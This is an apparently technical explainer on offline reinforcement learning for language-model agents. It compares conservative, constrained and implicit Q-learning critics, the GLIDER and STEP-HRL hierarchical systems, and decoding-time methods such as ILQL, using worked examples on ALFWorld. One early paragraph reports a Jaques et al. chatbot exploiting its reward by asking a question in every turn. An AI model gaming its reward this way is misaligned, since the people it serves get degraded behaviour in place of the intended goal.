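Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning keeps the agent close to actions that are likely in the log. A generative model learns which actions are likely in each state and proposes several candidates. A second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. The training targets also use the lower of two critics' estimates, which penalises unfamiliar states. For finite, deterministic environments, they proved that a version that uses a table instead of neural networks does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The neural-network version has no such guarantee. *Benchmarking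 Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2019 comparison on Atari games, found that existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning for discrete actions beat all of those algorithms.

KL control instead subtracts a penalty from the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $p$ is the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Jaques and colleagues use a pretrained language model as the reference and maximise the sum, over steps, of:

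$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives an action a probability of 0.01, and a new policy raises it to 0.5 while scaling down the other actions' probabilities by the same factor. The divergence at that step is about 1.6. If $c$ is 1, the penalty exceeds the whole reward for an ALFWorld task, so the change is never worthwhile. If $c$ is 0.1, completing the task counts for 10, and the change is worthwhile if it raises the success rate by more than 16 percentage points.

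Jaques and colleagues collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies from more than 40 different models. The rewards included positive sentiment in the user's words, longer conversations and questions asked by the bot. Ninety people then chatted with the trained bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. Ordinary Q-learning scored a total of 11.9, and the three versions with KL control scored between 14.0 and 14.7. Without KL control, the bot drifted away from normal language, asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. Part of that failure was reward exploitation, since the bot earned a reward for asking questions.

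In the same experiment, the researchers' version of batch-constrained Q-learning, which used proposals without a penalty, scored lowest, at 10.6. It sampled replies from the pretrained model and chose among them by Q-value. The researchers attributed the low score to the Q-network drifting so far from the language model that its estimates for ordinary sentences were no longer realistic. They thought it might also matter that their version left out the adjustment network.

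Staying close to the behaviour policy limits how much the agent can improve. Levine and colleagues warn that this policy, and every policy near it, may be much worse than the best policy the data could support. A log of random actions is the extreme case. It covers every action, so an unguarded critic has to extrapolate less, but a tight KL penalty would keep the agent close to random. The penalty also needs an explicit estimate of the behaviour policy. The cloned model from the first stage provides one, though it is only an approximation when the log mixes several agents.

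### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and change the critic's loss. The most common version is:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{log}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

The last term is the squared error against the target $y$, and the bracket is the penalty, weighted by $\alpha$. The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum over all actions, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the logged ones.

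Suppose a state has three actions, a logged one with an estimate of 0.3 and two unseen ones with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1. The soft maximum pushes each estimate down in proportion to $e^Q$, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26. The second part of the penalty pushes the logged action's estimate up with weight 1, for a net upward push of 0.68. The overrated action's estimate of 0.6 falls fastest, the other unseen action's falls more slowly, and the logged action's rises until the squared-error term balances the push.

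If $\alpha$ is large enough, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. This holds for the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single logged action may still be too high. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues also compared predicted values with the returns their agents earned. On all three tasks they checked, the conservative estimates were below the true returns, whereas other methods tended to overestimate.

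The table shows their results on Hopper, the robot in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The unguarded method is soft actor-critic, an algorithm designed for online use.

| Data | Unguarded | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Medium policy | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Expert policy | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
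| Random and expert, mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

On expert data, the penalty prevented a collapse but gave almost no improvement over cloning. It helped most on the mixed data, where cloning copied both good and bad behaviour but the critic could distinguish them. These robots have only a few joints to control, so the results are weak evidence of how well the penalty works when the actions are sentences.

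### How pessimism brings back the cloned policy

If $\alpha$ is very large, the squared error hardly matters and the critic minimises the penalty by making each action's share of $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ equal its frequency in the log. Suppose 20% of logged attempts in some state walk to the armchair and 80% put the remote control on the sofa. The critic then values putting the remote on the sofa 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) higher than walking to the armchair, whatever happened afterwards. An agent that samples actions in proportion to $e^Q$ reproduces the logged behaviour exactly, which is what cloning does. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) note in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* that the penalty on single tokens is the standard cross-entropy loss used for cloning.

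Smaller values of $\alpha$ have a milder version of the same effect. Kumar and colleagues proved that, without neural-network error, training a policy on conservative values amounts to maximising its return in the logged data minus a multiple of:

$$D(\pi, \pi_\beta)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. In the armchair example, $D$ is 0 for a policy that copies the log, 0.25 for one that always chooses the sofa, and 4 for one that always chooses the armchair. The penalty is therefore highest for the change that would fix the agent's mistake. Lowering the values of unseen actions thus has much the same effect as constraining the policy, and both do the most harm when the good action is rare in the log.

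*RankQ* (2026), which concerns agents that train offline and then continue online, identifies two further weaknesses. Nothing limits how far the penalty can lower the Q-values of unseen actions, so long training can make them very low. A later method, Cal-QL, sets a floor under the values, but both methods still raise the value of every logged action relative to every unseen one, even when the logged action is bad. If a logged attempt opens the same three drawers until the step limit, the penalty raises the values of those actions relative to a sensible command that no one tried. The reward of zero has to counteract this through the squared error. The penalty also lowers the value of a harmless rewording such as `ls -al`, which is also unseen.

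A more selective penalty would depend on the amount of evidence. In their 2022 comparison of offline reinforcement learning with cloning, Kumar and colleagues analyse an algorithm that subtracts from each reward a penalty that shrinks as the log contains more examples of that action in that state. This works well when states repeat. In text, most histories occur only once, so counts of exact matches can barely distinguish a reliable action from a lucky one.

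Developers have to tune the degree of pessimism. To score mathematical solutions, Qi and colleagues used a softened version of the conservative penalty, which beat Q-learning without the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The best setting was different on MATH, a harder set, where every scoring method did worse than taking the most common answer.

### Leaving unseen actions out of the targets

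The third approach avoids estimating the value of unseen actions. Implicit Q-learning, for example, takes an approximate maximum over the actions in the log, so its training targets never depend on extrapolation. Verma and colleagues (2026) use a language-model version of it for multi-turn fine-tuning, alongside a simpler method that trains the critic to predict the total reward that followed each logged action. The simpler method doesn't bootstrap, so errors can't spread back to earlier steps. But the value it assigns an action depends on how that attempt ended, so a good early step in a failed ALFWorld attempt gets a value of zero.

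This approach limits the agent to choices in the log. If a history appears with only one action, the critic has no alternative to compare it with and can learn only from similar histories elsewhere. The approach also protects against errors only during training. Snell and colleagues point out that if the agent later samples an unlikely token and uses the critic to score it, the value may still be wrong.

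### Measurements in language-model critics

Researchers have published few direct measurements of overestimation in language-model critics. The standard measurement is the value the critic predicted minus the return the agent earned. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports this difference for five tasks on real robots. A standard method overestimated the value of poor stretches of behaviour on all five, by between 0.019 and 0.114. However, the robots were training with human help rather than from a fixed log.

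The closest result for language-model agents concerns how well critics rank actions. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) studied critics from PPO, a common online algorithm, on ALFWorld and WebShop. They sampled several candidate actions from the same history and ran each one to the end of the task several times to estimate its true value. They then checked how often the critic ordered pairs of actions correctly. Its accuracy fell with distance from the end of the task, approaching chance in the third of histories furthest from the end. These critics received fresh attempts throughout training, whereas an offline critic doesn't, and most of the candidates it has to rank would be unseen.

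*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a generative critic with a standard one for mathematical reasoning. The generative critic's squared error was slightly lower on problems like those in training, and less than half the standard critic's on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. The standard critic's estimates therefore transferred much less well to unfamiliar text, but squared error does not show whether they were too high or too low.

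Liu and colleagues' procedure could fill the gap, because ALFWorld is a simulator and can run any command. A researcher would train a critic offline, use it to score commands missing from the log, and then run each command to measure its actual value.

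## How does the second stage learn from logged steps without leaving them?

The standard second stage trains a critic with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. A cloning step follows, using the weighting that Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR). Hu and colleagues use both methods in GLIDER, as do Zhen and colleagues in STEP-HRL.

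### Building the records

Both systems divide the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner writes a subtask, such as "find the second remote control". The executor writes commands until the subtask is complete, and then the planner writes the next one. Each attempt yields a set of records for each role. In the planner's records, the action is a subtask and the next state is the one in which the executor finishes it. In the executor's records, the action is a single command and the next state is the one a step later.

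The planner's reward is the sum of the environment's rewards during its subtask. The executor gets 1 for the command that completes the subtask and 0 for every other command. In the ScienceWorld task with the glass cup, Zhen and colleagues use two subtasks: go to the bathroom and focus on a non-living object, then move the object to the purple box. The rewards are:

| Command | Environment | Planner | Executor |
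|---|---|---|---|
| open door to bathroom | 0.08 | | 0 |
| go to bathroom | 0.17 | | 0 |
| focus on cup | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| move cup to purple box | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Splitting the task between a planner and an executor reduces the number of bootstrapping rounds a reward needs to reach early decisions. In the 30-command remote-control game, a planner might write four subtasks: find the first remote control, put it in the armchair, find the second, and put that in the armchair. The final reward then reaches the planner's first decision after three rounds instead of 29. The executor gains less in this game because finding the second remote control takes 24 commands, so the reward for that subtask needs 23 rounds to reach its first command.

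Separate rewards also distinguish a bad plan from bad execution. If the planner sets a pointless subtask and the executor completes it, the executor gets a reward of 1 and the planner gets nothing. This requires a way to decide when a subtask is complete. GLIDER includes a prompt for a language model to judge completion as true or false from the subtask, the commands, and the observations before and after them. In both GLIDER and STEP-HRL, the executor also reports with each command whether the subtask is finished. Zhen and colleagues list mistakes in these reports as a limitation of STEP-HRL, because ending a subtask too early or too late corrupts the records and biases the critic.

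### A summary in place of the history

Hu and colleagues' formulas include only the current observation and the task or subtask as input to each role, but their training sequences also contain earlier observations and actions. Zhen and colleagues likewise describe GLIDER as relying on the accumulated history.

STEP-HRL replaces the history with a summary. After each command, a third role, the summariser, reads the subtask, the previous summary, the command and the new observation, and writes an updated summary of at most 150 tokens. The executor then reads only the subtask, the summary and the latest observation. When a subtask ends, its last summary goes to the planner, which also reads the task, the list of completed subtasks and the current observation.

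For an ALFWorld search, the summary is a sentence on progress and a list of places already checked. After step 15 of the remote-control game, the list would contain the dresser, a side table, the sofa and four drawers. DeepSeek, which wrote the summaries for the demonstrations, had to copy object names exactly and could add a place to the list only after an observation confirmed that the target object was not there.

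A boiling task in ScienceWorld shows how the planner uses the summary. The executor put a pot of water on the stove and tried to switch it on, but the stove was broken. The final summary of that subtask recorded this, and the planner's next subtask was to take the pot to the foundry, where the executor used the blast furnace instead.

Summaries should also help the critic, which learns only from logged actions and so needs to compare different actions taken in similar states. Two attempts that reach the same drawer by different routes have different histories, but their summaries can be almost identical, so the log then contains several actions for nearly the same state. But if a summary leaves out something important, two situations that call for different actions will look alike.

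The summariser's extra calls to the model slow the agent down early in an attempt. Zhen and colleagues timed STEP-HRL against an ordinary agent that rereads its whole history. STEP-HRL took 1.8 seconds for the first step and the ordinary agent took 1.3. At step 20 they were roughly level (1.5 and 1.6 seconds), and at step 40 STEP-HRL was faster, at 1.6 seconds against 1.9. STEP-HRL's attempts on unseen ALFWorld tasks averaged 15.3 steps, so the typical attempt there ends before the summary saves any time. The summaries also help in training, because GPU memory has to fit the longest input in the data and short inputs of similar length waste less of it.

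### One model with several roles

The planner and executor share weights, and in STEP-HRL the summariser shares them too. A short instruction at the start of the input sets the model's role. Both groups built their systems on the open models Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Both systems train low-rank adapters rather than the whole model, in cloning and in the second stage. The adapters leave each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to it. Both systems use a rank of 16, so the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

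The critic consists of small networks, called value heads, on top of the same model. The model computes a vector for each token from that token and everything before it, so the vector at the last token of a command reflects both the state and the whole command. The Q head maps this vector to one number, $Q(s,a)$. A second head estimates the state value, $V(s)$.

The second head should read the vector at the last token of the state, before the command begins. If it read the vector at the end of the command, it could learn to match the Q-value exactly. Every advantage would then be zero, and the second stage would become plain cloning. Zhen and colleagues say only that both heads use the final token's vector, so anyone rebuilding the system has to choose which token the second head reads. They give each of the three roles its own pair of heads.

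Scoring whole commands keeps the chain of bootstrapping short. Implicit language Q-learning, an earlier method by Snell and colleagues, trains a critic on single tokens, so a 30-step attempt with eight-token commands has 240 decisions instead of 30. *ArCHer* (2024), an earlier method for training language agents over many turns, introduced the combination of a critic that scores whole utterances and a policy that works token by token. Its upper bound on the error in the estimated advantages is smaller than the token-level bound by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. For the 32-token limit on commands in GLIDER and STEP-HRL, that factor is between 5 and 6. Both bounds describe worst cases, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

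### Training the critic on logged actions

The Q head learns from this loss, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V_{\bar\psi}(s') - Q_\phi(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The Q head has weights $\phi$, the state-value head has weights $\psi$, and $\bar\psi$ is a slowly updated copy of $\psi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 in both systems. The target uses the state value $V(s')$ where Q-learning uses the maximum Q-value over next actions, so training never has to score an action that isn't in the log.

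The state value therefore has to approximate the value of the best logged action. Kostrikov and colleagues achieve this with a lopsided squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L_2^\tau\big(Q_{\bar\phi}(s,a) - V_\psi(s)\big)\Big], \qquad L_2^\tau(d) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(d<0)\big|\,d^2$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(d<0)$ is 1 when $d$ is negative and 0 otherwise. A logged action gets weight $\tau$, the expectile parameter, in the average if its Q-value is above the current state value, and weight $1-\tau$ if it is below. When $\tau$ is 0.5, the weights are equal and the state value is the ordinary average. When $\tau$ is above 0.5, actions with Q-values above the current state value get more weight than those below it, so the state value rises.

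Take a state in which half of the logged attempts chose an action worth 0.8 and half chose one worth 0.2. The loss is smallest when the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$\tau\,(0.8 - V) = (1-\tau)\,(V - 0.2), \qquad \text{so} \quad V = 0.2 + 0.6\,\tau$$

An expectile parameter $\tau$ of 0.5 gives a state value of 0.50, 0.7 gives 0.62, and 0.9 gives 0.74. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as $\tau$ approaches 1, the state value approaches the highest value among the logged actions, which is 0.8 here. They warn that setting $\tau$ close to 1 makes the training problem harder, and they used 0.7 for simulated walking robots and 0.9 for mazes. The state value also depends on how often each action appears in the log. If a tenth of the attempts had chosen the better action, a $\tau$ of 0.9 would give a state value of only 0.5.

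Kostrikov and colleagues learn a separate state value, rather than applying the lopsided error directly to the Q-value's targets, because a good result can also come from luck. Suppose an agent opens a drawer that contains the remote control in one room out of ten. Its future reward is worth 1 if the remote control is there and 0.5 if not, an average of 0.55. With an expectile parameter of 0.9, the lopsided error applied to these results would give 0.75, which is too high because the agent can't control its luck. The ordinary squared error in the Q loss averages over luck first, so the lopsided error then compares only actions. In text, few histories occur twice, so the Q head has to average across similar ones. If it memorises one lucky attempt, the Q-value will still be too high.

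The method needs bootstrapping when the log contains few complete successes. Kostrikov and colleagues built a small U-shaped maze and a log of one perfect route and 99 random ones. A simpler one-step method, which estimates the value of the logged behaviour and improves on it once, produced values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal, while IQL's values stayed close to optimal. In the two largest mazes of a standard benchmark, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find the exit, the one-step method scored 0.0 on both, conservative Q-learning about 15, and IQL 39.6 and 47.5. On nine walking datasets, some with many near-perfect attempts, IQL and conservative Q-learning had similar totals of 692.4 and 698.5.

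The copies $\bar\phi$ and $\bar\psi$ keep the targets steady. Without them, each update would shift the target that the next update aims at. After every training step, the copy moves a small fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the current weights:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\bar\phi + \rho\,\phi$$

Kostrikov and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.005, so half of the old copy remains after about 138 updates. GLIDER and STEP-HRL set it to 0.2, so half remains after about three. Run length may explain the difference. Kostrikov and colleagues made a million updates, whereas STEP-HRL made about 3,000 in ALFWorld (three passes over roughly 128,000 executor steps at a batch size of 128). A very slow copy would barely move in that time, but a fast one gives less protection against unstable targets.

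Kostrikov and colleagues also train two Q-networks and use the lower of their estimates, which guards against overestimating an action's value. *ArCHer* does the same. GLIDER and STEP-HRL describe only one Q-network.

### Where the value loss gets its actions

STEP-HRL's value loss matches the formula above. GLIDER's differs in one place:

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[L_2^\tau\big(Q_{\bar\phi}(s,a) - V_\psi(s)\big)\big]\Big]$$

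The states still come from the log, but the current policy $\pi_\theta$ generates the actions. The Q head therefore has to score many commands it was never trained on, which is the extrapolation IQL was designed to avoid.

The lopsided error makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, every unseen action in a state is truly worth 0.3, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary average over many sampled actions would give 0.30, because the errors cancel. An expectile parameter of 0.9 gives 0.47, and 0.95 gives 0.53. The overestimate enters the Q loss through $V(s')$ and spreads to earlier steps. For any fixed set of actions, an expectile parameter above 0.5 makes the state value more optimistic than the average, although Hu and colleagues describe the lopsided error as a guard against over-optimistic values. IQL guards against them by scoring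 only logged actions.

The formula is unlikely to be a one-off misprint, since Hu and colleagues repeat it on their conference poster. It may come from *ArCHer*, whose offline version also samples from the policy. *ArCHer* says the IQL loss is meant to restrict targets to actions the data support, but its formula does not do this. The formula also reverses the difference, writing it as $V - Q$. Taken literally, this would give a state value of 0.26 instead of 0.74 in the two-action example, although the surrounding text describes a higher expectile. Sampling from the policy makes sense in the online version of *ArCHer*, where the agent keeps trying its own actions and the critic can learn from the results.

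Several things limit the damage in GLIDER. The policy starts as a clone of the expert and changes slowly, so most of the commands it samples should resemble logged ones. It also trains only on logged actions, so it does not directly learn to produce the overrated commands. Hu and colleagues report that the second stage improved their agent. Their program may use logged actions for the critic after all, since their pseudocode has no step that generates commands for it. The size of the risk depends on the expectile parameter, which they do not report.

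### From advantages to weights

Peng and colleagues derived the weights from a constrained problem. The new policy should have as high an average advantage as possible, while its KL divergence from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ stays below a fixed limit. The solution is:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\;\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how far the policy may move, and lowering it loosens the limit. Any action with zero probability under the behaviour policy also has zero probability under $\pi^*$.

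Training a network to match $\pi^*$ turns out to be weighted cloning, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_\phi(s,a) - V_\psi(s)}{\lambda}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right]$$

The sum is the cloning loss from the first stage. The exponential multiplies it by one number, so every token in the command gets the same weight. The developer needs no separate model of the behaviour policy, because averaging over the log already reflects how often each action occurred. *AWAC* (2020), the method that Hu and colleagues follow for this loss, avoids such a model on the grounds that methods with one tend to be too conservative.

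Peng and colleagues found that subtracting the state value was crucial. If both logged actions in some state lead to success and are worth 0.95, weights based on the Q-value alone would be about 13,400 each at a temperature of 0.1, compared with about 3,000 for the better action in the earlier example. Training would concentrate on a state where the choice between the logged actions makes no difference. With the state value subtracted, both actions get a weight of 1.

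In the earlier example, an expectile parameter of 0.9 gives a state value of 0.74, so the better action has an advantage of +0.06 and the worse one has an advantage of −0.54. The table shows the resulting weights and how a policy that fits the weighted data perfectly would act.

| Temperature | Weight of the better action (0.8) | Weight of the worse action (0.2) | Probability of the better action | Average value of the choice |
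|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.57 | 65% | 0.59 |
| 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.005 | 99.8% | 0.80 |

At 0.95, one of the two temperatures that Zhen and colleagues report, the policy still takes the worse action about a third of the time, and its KL divergence from the log is 0.05. At 0.1, it almost never takes the worse action, and the divergence is 0.68, just under the maximum of 0.69 for a policy that stays within the two logged actions.

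Most choices in ALFWorld differ in value by much less than 0.6. A detour that wastes two commands lowers the discounted return from 1 to 0.98. With a temperature of 0.95, the direct command gets only 2% more weight than the detour, and the policy's probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 50.5%. Values in both systems lie between 0 and 1 if each subtask counts as a separate episode, so the best action gets at most 2.9 times the weight of the worst one in the same state. At these settings, the second stage is close to plain cloning on a larger dataset. Some of its benefit may therefore come from the additional attempts, most of which succeeded in STEP-HRL, rather than the critic.

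Kostrikov and colleagues used much sharper weights. They multiply the advantage by a number $\beta$ instead of dividing by a temperature. Their values of 3 for the walking robots and 10 for the mazes correspond to temperatures of 0.33 and 0.1. In the mazes, the robot also loses 1 for every step before it reaches the goal, so one wasted step can change the advantage by 1. The weights then become huge, so they cap them at 100. Zhen and colleagues use $\beta$ for a temperature, so copying the value 10 into their method would flatten the weights instead of sharpening them, and the better action in the example would get only 6% more weight than the worse one.

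The weights are always positive, so if a failed attempt contains the only logged action for some state, the loss still raises that action's probability, though by less than for a good action. Under this loss, a poor action loses probability only when the policy learns to prefer another action in a similar state, although Zhen and colleagues write that failed attempts help the model learn to penalise poor actions.

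### How the two systems run the training

Each training step draws a batch of records and updates the Q head, the state value, the policy and the slow copies. In Kostrikov and colleagues' version, the policy has no influence on the critic, so a developer can finish training the critic first. GLIDER and STEP-HRL update the critic and the policy together, except that STEP-HRL trains the critic alone for the first 100 steps, because new value heads start with random weights and their early advantages are meaningless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the original method, which computes all three losses on logged actions.

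Many settings are identical. GLIDER's cloning also takes five passes, and both groups use a learning rate of 0.0001 for cloning and for the critic, and 0.00001 for the policy in the second stage. Zhen and colleagues took their ratio of expert to collected data, one to two, from GLIDER. GLIDER's cloning loss has an additional penalty on long outputs, to keep plans and commands short. The remaining settings are:

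| Second-stage setting | GLIDER | STEP-HRL |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 4 | 3 |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 in the main text, 128 in the appendix |
| Expectile parameter | not reported | 0.95 |
| Temperature of the weights | 0.99 | 0.95 in the text, 1 in the settings table |
| Steps with the critic alone | not reported | 100 |

The conflicting temperatures make little difference. In the example with two actions, the better action's weight is 1.88 times the worse one's at a temperature of 0.95 and 1.82 times at a temperature of 1. The expectile parameter of 0.95 raises the state value from 0.74 to 0.77, which lowers both weights by the same factor and so leaves their ratio unchanged.

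When STEP-HRL's cloned agent collects its attempts, the planner and summariser sample their text with some randomness, so different attempts follow different plans. The executor always writes its most likely command, because sampling could produce commands that the environment rejects. The cloned executor therefore never tries two different commands for exactly the same input. Its critic can compare commands only where the expert chose differently, or where similar inputs led the executor to different commands. GLIDER's logs should contain more variety, because several versions of the agent produced them.

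## How is a critic's judgement turned into better behaviour?

A critic can only score a command that already exists, so an agent needs a way to use those scores to write better commands. Researchers call this step policy extraction, and the choice of method can matter a great deal. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one critic for an agent that operates Android phones, then used it to train policies by several methods. The worst policy completed 19.4% of its test tasks and the best 58.0%.

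Offline reinforcement learning often does worse than imitation, and researchers usually blame an inaccurate critic. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) tests that explanation by studying critic training and policy extraction separately.

Language-model agents use four main routes:

- At decoding time, the developer leaves the cloned model as it is and uses the critic to shift its token probabilities while it writes.
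- In ranking, the agent writes several commands and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Developers can also train the agent to imitate that choice.
- Weighted cloning, which GLIDER and STEP-HRL use, repeats the logged commands with more weight on the good ones.
- A clipped policy update raises the probability of good logged commands and lowers that of bad ones, within limits on each change.

The remote-control task shows how differently these routes use the same estimates. When the agent is holding the second remote control, 20% of the logged attempts walk to the armchair, which is worth 1, and 80% put the remote control on the sofa, which is worth 0.5. The critic estimates both values correctly. The cloned agent acts in nearly the same proportions, but it gives a 1% probability to throwing the remote control in the garbage can, a command that no logged attempt used. That command is worth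 0, but the critic estimates it at 1.2.

| Route | Armchair | Sofa | Garbage can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| Decoding-time shift, multiplier 1 | 29% | 69% | 2% |
| Decoding-time shift, multiplier 10 | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| Best of 4 candidates | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Best of 16 candidates | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| Weighted cloning, temperature 1 | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Weighted cloning, temperature 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
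| One clipped update | 50% | 47% | 3% |

The clipped update in the table can cut a bad command's probability by at most 40%, and the freed probability goes to the other commands in proportion to their probabilities. The weighted-cloning rows show the result of a perfect fit to the weighted data.

Decoding-time shifts and ranking both let the critic score commands that are not in the log, so a large error there can mislead the agent. Weighted cloning avoids this error in the example because it never scores the garbage can. However, the example favours weighted cloning because the log contains both the good and the bad command for the same state. If a history appears only once in the log, weighted cloning has no other command to favour, whereas ranking can consider new ones.

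### Shifting token probabilities at decoding time

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the origin of the decoding-time route for offline-trained language models. It treats every token as a separate action. A cloned model supplies the usual token probabilities, and a second model estimates a Q-value for each possible next token and a state value for the text so far. The agent then samples from:

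$$\pi(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a \mid h)\; e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $\pi_\beta$ is the cloned model and $\beta$ is the multiplier. This is the distribution that weighted cloning trains a network to match, with $\beta$ in place of one divided by the temperature. ILQL computes it while generating text, so a developer can change $\beta$ without retraining.

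Working with tokens takes little compute, because one pass through the value model scores the whole vocabulary. It also exposes the agent to the critic's errors on unlikely tokens. A cloned model gives almost every token, however senseless, some probability. Suppose the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 1% and the critic overrates them all by 0.5, while the sensible tokens have an advantage of 0. With a multiplier of 10, the shift makes each senseless token about 148 times more likely relative to the sensible ones, and their combined probability rises to about 60%.

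Snell and colleagues name two remedies. A developer can remove the least likely tokens before applying the shift, or train the critic with conservative Q-learning's penalty on individual tokens.

The researchers preferred the penalty because it needed less tuning afterwards, and found that a small penalty weight below 1 usually worked. The weight needed careful tuning in early experiments, when they decoded from the penalised critic alone, without the cloned model.

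The system uses three copies of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019: the cloned model, the value model, and a slowly updated copy of the value model. Two of them run when the agent generates text. Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### What ILQL achieved

Snell and colleagues first tested whether the critic could learn from sequences of good decisions scattered across bad attempts. They used Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a word and learns after each guess which letters were right. Their dataset came from a strong player, a moderate player, and a player that copied the strong one's first two guesses and then played badly. If half of the attempts with the strong opening fail, the opening's average result can be worse than the moderate player's. A one-step method, like the one in Kostrikov and colleagues' maze test, chose the moderate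 player's route, whereas ILQL chose the strong opening because its state values approximate the value of the best logged continuation. ILQL also beat the one-step method on real Wordle games posted on Twitter.

The next test was a dialogue in which the agent asks questions about a hidden image. The agent loses 1 point each turn until another model can identify the image from the answers. A harder version of the reward takes off 2 points whenever the other speaker answers "yes" or "no", and the strictest version also penalises replies such as "I can't tell".

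| Method | Standard reward | Penalty for yes/no answers | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Cloning the best dialogues only | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step method | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The human dialogues were already close to optimal under the standard reward, and all four methods scored within the margin of error of one another. ILQL outperformed the other methods when the reward penalised questions that people often asked.

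Snell and colleagues trained agents on 4 million Reddit comments to write replies that a filter would not mark as toxic, with 0 as the best score. ILQL and the one-step method both scored 0.0, compared with −0.74 for cloning only non-toxic comments and −3.51 for cloning all comments. With real upvotes as the reward, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and the one-step method 6.23. These tasks involve writing one reply, so they test the decoding method more than planning over many steps.

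### Reports of instability since

ILQL's scores in the 2022 tests varied little with its settings. But Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *DigiRL*, an earlier paper on phone agents, that they chose a simpler method because methods like ILQL need several models and can converge slowly and depend heavily on their settings.

In *Digi-Q*, Bai and colleagues trained a whole vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) with 3 billion parameters as a critic by bootstrapping, the method ILQL uses to train its critic. To check the critic, they labelled actions in 483 states by hand as good or bad and compared these labels with the critic's advantages. They had to adjust the learning rate and how fast the slow copy was updated repeatedly, and beyond a certain point, further training made the critic less accurate. They suspect known problems with bootstrapping in large models,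 but did not establish the cause.

Verma and colleagues compared ILQL with their simpler critic, which does not bootstrap. ILQL did better in five of seven comparisons, but not consistently. With Llama-3-8B on WebShop and a small dataset, ILQL averaged 0.30 out of 1 for matching the requested product, and the simpler critic averaged 0.24. With ten times as much data, ILQL averaged 0.31 and the simpler critic 0.38. The pattern reversed in a game of twenty questions, where ILQL scored lower on the small dataset (0.38 against 1.01) and higher on the large one (2.60 against 2.22).

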